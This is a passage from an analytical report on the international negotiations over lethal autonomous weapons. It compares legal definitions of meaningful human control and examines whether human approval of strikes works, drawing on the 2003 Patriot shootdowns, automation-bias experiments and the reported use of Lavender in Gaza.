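| Human judgement and control | "is needed" | Disputed | Became "control and human judgement" |
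| Limit on the number of engagements | "should" | Goes further | Deleted |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | "should" | Goes further | Unclear |
| Review of new weapons | "should" | Already compulsory for parties to *Additional Protocol I* | "must", within each state's existing obligations |
| Review of significant modifications | "should" | More explicit | Deleted |

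Turkey added that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. It also opposed using the elements as the basis for a binding instrument. France and Portugal also noted that the text was not a treaty, but concluded only that delegates could be flexible about its wording, since negotiators could refine it later. The United States described the remaining legal questions as technical. It said that because states belong to different treaties, the text should present something as a legal principle only if it is one, and should state it accurately.

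Austria was much less satisfied. A week after the adoption, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate a treaty based on what remained. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly says that the report falls short of the progress states had made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

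### The definition in paragraph 25

While the duties shrank, the definition of the weapons they apply to grew, because paragraph 25 of the adopted report replaced "functionally integrated" with the looser "operating together". Before the adoption, Robert in den Bosch recorded the GGE's understanding that the whole definition, including the lethal result, depends on what a weapon is capable of doing. Its intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and the GGE had considered and not adopted proposals that would have made them relevant. A gun that normally shoots down missiles would therefore seem to count if it could also attack a crewed aircraft by itself. The protocol on blinding lasers takes the opposite approach, covering only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. A capability test is harder to evade, because a government cannot exclude a weapon by declaring another purpose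 for it. But the test also covers many weapons that nobody is proposing to ban, which probably makes states more reluctant to attach strict duties to the definition.

In den Bosch also explained how a category of targets differs from a "specific group of targets". If the user sets a category, such as air-defence radars, and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. This implies that a weapon restricted to that group falls outside the definition. The 2012 US directive uses almost the same phrase as "specific group of targets" for semi-autonomous weapons.

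The distinction is sensible but may be difficult to apply. Suppose an officer identifies a column of twelve armoured vehicles and sends munitions to attack it. By the time the munitions arrive, the column has split up and is moving through civilian traffic. The officer chose the group, but the software has to identify which vehicles still belong to it. A rule on autonomous weapons should prevent mistakes in that step.

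Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough and the definition "a mixed success". His doubts about "operating together" and "capable" matter for weapons reviews. If a surveillance sensor or analytical software is part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack, a state may have to review it as a weapon under Article 36. Sari does not think a broad definition is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether states intended this result. The same sensor might serve a missile battery one day and a border patrol the next, so a reviewer would also have to decide which of its combinations with other systems to examine.

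### The limits the Red Cross wanted

The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for a treaty, but incomplete. In its August working paper, it asked states to keep the existing clauses, especially the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects and the requirement of predictability, and to add two new ones. The GGE dropped both of the clauses the ICRC had emphasized and adopted neither of the ones it had proposed.

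The first proposal was to ban developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The CCW's protocol on mines defines an anti-personnel mine in nearly the same words. A weapon that recognises tanks would remain lawful even though tanks have people inside, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

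This proposal does well on enforceability because it names the forbidden conduct, and an inspector with access to the weapon could check whether its target profile includes people. The difficulties would be getting that access and dealing with profiles that soldiers can replace in the field with a software update.

Some of the ICRC's reasons concerned who might acquire the weapons, rather than the difficulty of recognising a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Police and security forces might acquire them, and human rights law allows police and security forces to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire them too. Better technology for identifying people would not resolve these concerns.

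The second proposal would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC wanted to exclude objects that are only temporarily military, like a borrowed lorry. It said that earlier rolling texts, including the December draft, had contained such a restriction. But the December draft referred more loosely to "military objects", which could include the lorry while soldiers were using it. Even that recommendation had disappeared by July.

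One military argument against the restriction is that an army under fire from rocket launchers on converted civilian lorries might be unable to use autonomous weapons against them, which would give its enemy a reason to convert more lorries. The ICRC essentially answers that the risk of hitting the wrong lorry is too high. States that already accept that risk with crewed aircraft would want to know how much higher it is with autonomous weapons, and the working paper does not give a figure.

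### The November conference

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November.

Peru tried to move from the elements to negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027, 15 more in 2028, and a draft protocol at the end. Seven countries from different regions had suggested a faster schedule, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

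On 29 October, 163 countries in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying it had to be binding, so a government could vote for it and still prefer guidelines. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the conference, is a better measure of support for a treaty. Its count is still large, but it is 65 lower than the number of countries that voted for the resolution.

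Among the opponents, Russia had again argued against new restrictions at the September preparatory meeting and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United States had praised the draft elements and considered them robust enough to advance the discussion, but it did not want them to become a treaty. Løvold writes that both countries preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

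European governments differed more in emphasis than in principle. Austria wanted a protocol and argued that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. Norway asked for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations. Britain put more weight on preserving the consensus and finding a broadly supported way forward, and its September statement did not ask for a treaty. China, whose position matters at least as much, spoke only of a "mutually acceptable mandate".

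The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise two-year drafting mandate that left the instrument's legal form open. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the conference left it to the GGE to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. If so, the United States or Russia could block a GGE recommendation for a protocol, and Austria could block one for guidelines.

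The foreign ministry of Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Ziegler also reproduces a Swissinfo report that Stop Killer Robots and other groups found the mandate disappointing and saw it as the lowest common denominator. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a watered-down agreement. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had told states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources".

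The Swiss reading of the GGE's task is accurate. The group previously had to formulate elements, and now it has to draft the instrument itself, which will force states to decide which paragraphs to include and how to word them. But the critics are right that states opposing a treaty have conceded nothing on whether the result will bind them. Those states can also reopen the elements, because the GGE recommended endorsing them without prejudice to future discussions. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and some of the 98 states may now prefer to negotiate in a forum where no single government can block them.

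## Can meaningful human control be defined as a legal test?

The clause on control and human judgement in the Geneva elements goes back to a phrase that Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, began to promote in 2013. The group wanted states to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote for the Geneva talks of April 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, does not control the result in any real sense. Roff and Moyes deliberately left open what lies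 between these two cases. They treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to work out what kind of control they want.

That openness helped the phrase spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that anyone can understand it, and that its ambiguity can help governments with different positions find common ground. The phrase also let diplomats put aside the argument over where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask how much control people should have over any weapon. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also called the requirement "little more than an empty box".

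Leaving "control" undefined would make poor law because states interpret it differently, as an online consultation in May 2025 showed. Reaching Critical Will reports that South Africa took "control" to mean directly operating the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process, and "judgement" to mean the higher decision on when and how to use it. Australia counted design, testing and the setting of parameters as control. A commander who sets a munition's search area, launches it and then stops overseeing it has therefore exercised control in the Australian sense, but probably only judgement in the South African one.

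Several people and institutions have tried to define meaningful human control, and two weapons are useful for comparing their definitions. One is a ship's gun like the Phalanx, in automatic mode on the open sea. It fires at anything that moves like an incoming missile, while an officer watches and can switch it off. The other is a munition that an army launches to search five kilometres of road beside a town for armoured vehicles. It recognises them by their shape and can circle for an hour, and nobody can watch through its camera or call it back.

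### Four elements of control

Roff and Moyes proposed four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the surroundings in which it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and there is a way to intervene in time.
- People answer for what they start, to a certain standard.

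This ranges from weapons design to the courts, but it centres on the individual attack. Somebody at the tactical level must make a legal judgement about each attack, and a general's approval of the campaign is not enough. A weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

The ship's gun does well on these elements because its surroundings are simple, the officer's information is current, and the gun has an off switch. For systems that work faster than people, Roff and Moyes also accept intervention by another system. The munition does much worse because nobody can intervene, and Roff and Moyes write that commanders can predict outcomes less well as the surroundings become more complex, the area larger and the time longer.

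Yet each element only has to be present to a "sufficient" degree. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that this degree may be difficult to specify and regard where to draw the line as a political choice. A court could establish that the commander's information was forty minutes old and that the munition could not be recalled, but it could not determine from the four elements whether that was too little control.

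The requirement of a new order for each new attack looks firmer. Roff and Moyes want it to stop armies from treating ever larger operations as a single "attack". But the rule depends on what counts as one attack, and they accept that this is unsettled, including how far apart its strikes may be in distance and time. Negotiators could fix this by writing limits on distance and time into the definition of an attack. An inspector could then compare a weapon's settings with those limits.

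### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from philosophy instead of military practice. They use John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. The theory requires that the process leading to an action can respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and that the process is the person's own. Someone overcome by a phobia causes their own behaviour but does not control it in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

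The first is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. To make this more exact, they use conditions from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system tracks whether children are present at the target if it would register them when they were there and would not register any when there were none. The system must also behave as the responsible people's reasons require, and change its behaviour if those reasons change.

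A correct answer is not enough, because a system can be right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow instead and would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

On the open sea, an object that flies fast and low towards a warship is almost certainly a hostile missile, so the ship's gun responds to approximately the right thing. In a busy strait with friendly aircraft overhead, it might respond to the wrong thing. The munition could have the husky problem if most of the armoured vehicles in its training images stood on muddy tracks. Even a munition that recognised tanks perfectly would fail near the town if it could not recognise a queue of civilian cars beside the tank, because it would attack when the commander would see the cars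 as a reason to hold fire.

The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can always be traced to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of avoiding a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, users of an autonomous system have to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have to make that check possible. An officer who never asked how the munition responds to civilian cars would be responsible for the result. If the manufacturer had concealed the problem, it would be responsible instead.

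Courts could apply much of the tracing condition, since they already investigate who knew what and who should have checked. The tracking condition is better suited to a test range, where an inspector could show the munition tanks with and without cars beside them, on mud and on tarmac, and count how often it held fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, but they leave the required level to be set for each purpose.

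They also leave open whose reasons count. A system may track the reasons of its operator, its designers or even legislators, and people who accept the condition can still disagree about which moral norms a weapon should follow. A treaty could settle part of this by naming the law of war as the source of those reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in existing accounts that he thought had to be resolved before designers could use them.

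A system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue a bad goal, so passing this test would not make an attack lawful. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the strike, so a munition that reliably held fire for civilian cars could qualify even if its commander was asleep. This is very different from what most campaigners mean by control.

### Different control for different missions

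Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person involved at the time of the attack, to a degree that depends on the mission. They want people to prevent malfunctions from killing legally protected people, to be answerable for violations, and to ensure that a moral agent decides about human lives. They doubt that any single formula can secure all three for every weapon. For example, a formula strict enough for a weapon searching a city would stop a missile shield from working.

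They therefore propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | Where the proposal accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | Everywhere, as the default |
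| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose during planning; people or occupied targets where no civilians are present |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Exclusively defensive systems |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within a mission set at activation | No exception proposed |

The ship's gun, at level 4, would be lawful as a defensive system, but the munition, at level 5, would be unlawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard loitering, learning and swarming as reasons to require level 1 or 2, so the munition's circling also counts against it. The army would have to add a video link and let a person choose each vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's earlier position that commanders can exercise sufficient control while planning, because the conditions that justified a launch may change while the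 weapon is in the air.

This proposal is the easiest to inspect, because a weapon's software determines whether it can fire before a person has approved the target, and its logs should show which mode the crew used. Borderline cases are harder. Later versions of the Phalanx can also fire at small boats, so whether the gun is "exclusively defensive" may depend on its setting. An army could also move the munition from level 2 to level 5 with a software update, or do so on the day jamming cuts the video link.

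The larger problem is political. The strict default applies until states agree on an exception, so even the ship's gun would be unlawful at first. In a body that works by consensus, one hostile government could block the exception that every navy's missile defences need. Amoroso and Tamburrini expected the prospect of exceptions to reassure military powers, but those powers would surely insist on writing the main exceptions into the treaty before they signed it. One side benefit is that states might have to tell one another which weapons they operate below the default level and why, which would give inspectors a declaration to check.

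### Limits on the weapon

The ICRC puts more weight on restricting the weapon than on specifying what a person does during each attack. Reaching Critical Will reports that, at the May 2025 consultation, the ICRC said human control need not be direct and physical at all times, but people must control the weapon's effects. It mainly proposes limiting the type of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. In 2021 it also called for human supervisors who can deactivate the weapon in time, and for limits on the situations in which these weapons are used, such as keeping them away from civilians.

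The ship's gun easily fits this scheme. Missiles are military objectives by nature, the gun defends only the space around the ship, and an officer supervises it. The munition also satisfies the four main limits, at least on paper, because it attacks only armoured vehicles, along one road, for one hour, and can strike once. The lack of supervision and the presence of the town rule it out. A treaty that kept the four limits but dropped the other requirements would allow the munition.

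An inspector could read most of these limits from the mission settings. But the ICRC does not specify how many minutes or square kilometres are acceptable, and a single figure would be hard to defend because an hour is short on an empty plain but long beside a school when lessons are about to end. Negotiators could set different ceilings for open sea, open country and populated areas, as traffic law does for motorways and town streets. The ceilings would be somewhat arbitrary, like the figure in the blinding-laser protocol, but an inspector could see when one had been breached.

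### The chair's questions about context

Robert in den Bosch, the GGE's chair, tried to clarify the newer phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in a background paper for the May 2025 consultation. He asked whether people always need direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether they can sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand. He also asked which contextual features should determine how much control is needed and when. *Human Rights Watch's Statement CCW Group Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025) interprets his paper as implying that a kill switch is direct control and pre-set parameters are indirect control, and criticises it for not making clear whether these are the only examples.

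Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to control the weapon mostly before it selects its target. France wanted the mission limited in time, space and objectives, and thought some situations would require more, such as the ability to deactivate the weapon where feasible. Ireland suggested that a weapon on the open sea might need less direct control than one in a town, and that people must exercise more judgement where targets are hard to distinguish.

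These answers clearly permit the ship's gun, which is under both kinds of control, but leave the munition undecided. The munition is under only indirect control and operates near civilians, so it needs more control than the gun, but nobody said how much more. A court could weigh such factors case by case, as courts do when deciding whether someone acted reasonably. An inspector could verify only that the army had considered them. Delegates were still debating the phrase in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

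Human Rights Watch would have decided against the munition. It argued that people must exercise control at the time of an attack, rather than long before it, because they have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in conditions that change quickly. It added that the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to press it. This is a problem for the ship's gun too, since a missile may leave the officer only a few seconds to act.

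Human Rights Watch also distrusted the reliance on context. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could safely fire them at tanks in a desert, but states repeatedly used them in cities and towns. The organisation therefore wanted the available level of control to determine where an army may use a weapon, instead of letting the place determine the level of control. This is a good argument for fixing some requirements in the design, because an army can move a munition from the desert to a town faster than it can add a data link.

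A legal test must also specify what happens when a weapon fails it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pointed out that the December 2025 draft called for control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. The organisation cared more about that prohibition than about which phrase the text used. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes other observers who went further and wanted the text to say that people must always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. Read literally, that requirement could outlaw the ship's gun in automatic mode, which is meant to select and engage missiles without waiting for a person.

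### Three objections to a legal requirement

At the May 2025 consultation, Australia shared the American view that control is only a means and that no existing rule requires it, but accepted the phrase as a compromise. Britain conceded that IHL does not deliberately require control, but said that people cannot ensure compliance unless they can make informed judgements and control a weapon's effects. Austria replied that states are free to create new rules for new problems, as they did in the treaty on cluster munitions.

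The American description of existing law is defensible, but it is not a reason against a new rule, which could prohibit what existing law permits. In the convoy example, launching the munition over a clear road may well be lawful under IHL, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would forbid it. Roff and Moyes add that merely requiring armies to obey the law achieves little when they can reinterpret terms such as "attack" to suit a new technology.

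The objection that control is too vague to bind anyone is harder to answer. Russia called the newer phrase subjective, and the United States warned that each state would apply it according to its own policies. South Korea agreed that new rules were needed but shared the worry, and asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed. Austria suggested an annex of good practices.

IHL already contains vague words, but a commander applying "excessive" at least knows to compare civilian harm with military advantage, whereas "meaningful" does not identify anything to compare. The group Article 36 (2025) called the link between human control and legal compliance central to the whole draft. It later told delegates that "meaningful human control" was an "overarching shorthand" for more specific obligations. The shorthand can help a court interpret the specific rules and deal with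 cases they do not cover, but it cannot replace them. If negotiators weaken those rules, keeping the phrase will not preserve the legal test.

Crootof raises the most serious objection, which is that a control requirement could lead to more deaths. Nobody can approve each shot quickly enough to stop a salvo of missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive systems deals with that case, but not with the munition. If trials showed that the munition struck civilian vehicles half as often as drone pilots did, requiring a person to choose each target would lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of the requirement can reply that no such trials exist, but their case then depends on the machines remaining worse than people.

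### If machines obeyed the law better than soldiers

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, try to avoid that dependence. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and still object to the weapons. Their reason is that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so soldiers can always decline to fire.

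Their main illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, as discussed by the philosopher Michael Walzer. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot at him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

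Other writers have concluded from such stories that machines lack compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky find this argument weak because machines also lack anger and cruelty. Their own argument rests on a soldier's ability to choose, whatever the motive, even a whim. They connect this ability with human dignity, because people need to feel that their lives are not decided in advance. When a soldier can choose, the soldier keeps some agency and the person targeted can hope to be spared. They fear that armies with autonomous weapons might move from using some of the force the law allows to using all of it, all the time, against every lawful target.

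The argument applies to the munition, because armoured vehicles have crews, but not to the ship's gun when it shoots down missiles, which have nobody in them to spare. How strongly it applies to the munition depends on what the munition replaces. A drone pilot watching a tank crew climb out to wash might let them live, but an artillery crew firing at map coordinates would never see them. A commander can also build in restraint, for example by programming the munition to ignore vehicles driving away from the front. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that weapons programmed to hold back would weaken their argument, although they point out that such mercy would itself be scripted. They also accept that a large reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss of choice.

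Turning this into law is difficult. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support in IHL's general principle of humanity but warn against relying on it too much. In 2009 the ICRC used general principles to argue that soldiers must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but important states largely rejected the idea. Deriving new duties from humanity would also let military lawyers derive new permissions from military necessity.

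Shany and Shereshevsky consider human rights law a stronger basis. The UN Human Rights Committee, on which Shany served, interprets the right to life as including a life with dignity. It has said that states should not put autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement into operation unless they have established that using them conforms with that right. IHL normally takes precedence in combat as the more specialised body of law. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law can still fill the gap because IHL does not address this aspect of dignity, just as it barely addresses data protection. They admit that states may not accept this, and would prefer a specific new rule to a reinterpretation of IHL.

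In practice, the burden of proof would shift to the state that wanted an autonomous weapon. It would have to show, ideally in its weapons review, that the weapon was likely to improve compliance enough to compensate for the loss of human choice. This approach identifies a responsible party and a procedure, but it sets no threshold for how large the improvement must be, and the state would be judging its own case.

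The control they require is also rather limited. They define it as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement, and a formal ability to choose is enough, even under heavy pressure. Their objection therefore does not cover software that recommends targets, because a soldier who usually defers to it can still refuse. On this view, an officer who approves a hundred recommendations in a row without questioning any of them still has the required control. By Roff and Moyes's standard, there is no human control at all if that officer does not understand what they are approving.

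## Does a person who approves a strike control it?

The simplest way to write human control into law would be to require a person to approve every strike before the weapon fires. This rule does well on the five questions because it requires a specific act from an identifiable operator, and the weapon's log can show whether that act came before the shot. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS did not include this requirement. The rule would protect people only if operators refused bad strikes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

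### Approval, veto and launch

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale distinguishes approval before a strike, a veto over it and control only at launch. Engineers describe approval as having a human "in the loop" and a veto as having one "on the loop". The main practical difference is that if the person does nothing, the strike goes ahead under a veto but not when approval is required.

The Patriot air-defence system, which the US Army has fielded since 1984, can work in either of the first two ways. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with it for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

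| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each strike | The weapon does not fire | No fixed limit, but an incoming missile may leave a minute or less |
| Supervision with a veto | The weapon fires | Until the shot, or until impact if the operator can abort |
| Control only at launch | The weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile | As long as planning allows, then none |

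People use labels for human control loosely. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has advertised automated operation with "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but an override lets a person veto an attack without requiring anyone to approve it. A treaty would do better to specify what the weapon does when nobody responds than to rely on these labels.

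A veto also depends on the operator staying alert. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably.

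### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts that the two aircraft were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and that three airmen died. According to an Army Research Laboratory report by Hawley, two of the eleven Patriot engagements in that phase of the Iraq war, or 18 per cent, were friendly fire.

The Tornado was returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew interrogated the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply, most likely because its power supply had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their rules of engagement allowed this as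 self-defence, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On this account people did decide to fire, but they had little information beyond the machine's classification. The British inquiry found the classification criteria far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked information about the wider airspace. One of the two sets of codes for recognising friendly aircraft had not been loaded.

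Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Some days later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

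An auditor reading the log of that engagement would see a human order followed by a launch. The launch required that order, but the person who gave it did not mean to fire.

The general who asked about vigilance also suspected "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier cause, the way armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases. The British findings give some support to both explanations. The crew's training encouraged trust, the criteria they trusted were poor, and a rule requiring human approval would not have changed the training or the criteria.

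The Patriot also shows what can happen to a vague legal duty of control. Hawley reports that American air and missile defences had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined and that had little effect on how the Army developed or used them. Officials considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

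After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, required them to get its specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that permission to be obtained. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. The soldiers under its protection stood to lose an effective defence, since a Pentagon advisory board called Patriot's missile defence in that war a "substantial success" despite the deaths, as SpaceNews reported.

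### What experiments show about trust in machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Until recently, researchers had hardly tested either in military settings.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

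People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these percentages measure how often each group relied on AI, not how often doing so led to a mistake.

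In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per cent.

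Those percentages look low partly because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because they counted anyone who kept their original answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of rounds suggests that this included people whose answer was already right.

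Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets took part three years after the public did, and all studied at one American academy. The cadets responded sensibly to information about the adviser, changing their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not.

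A more important difference from combat is that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the machine's classification first. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

Research outside the military suggests that expertise and a stake in the result both reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with little reason to check carefully. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that most experiments in this area still use novices, that about a third only simulate the AI, and that researchers have no uniform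 measure. These experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting how an experienced targeting officer would behave weeks into a war.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon may therefore make its supervisors less careful.

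Operators' distrust of a system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Ding includes the same disaster among his cases of flawed software development, so there is no agreed explanation.

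### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegations of rubber-stamping concern Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender only recommended targets, so it was not an autonomous weapon. It is relevant because a person reportedly approved every strike, as the simplest rule would require.

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains that Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that officers set the score above which someone could become a target. Being in a chat group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could apparently raise a person's score.

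In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers had often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system made errors in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage in which a source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Another source, quoted by the Guardian and then in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, claimed to have added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources also described superiors constantly shouting for more targets.

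The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement to the Guardian, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said military directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It also said commanders assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

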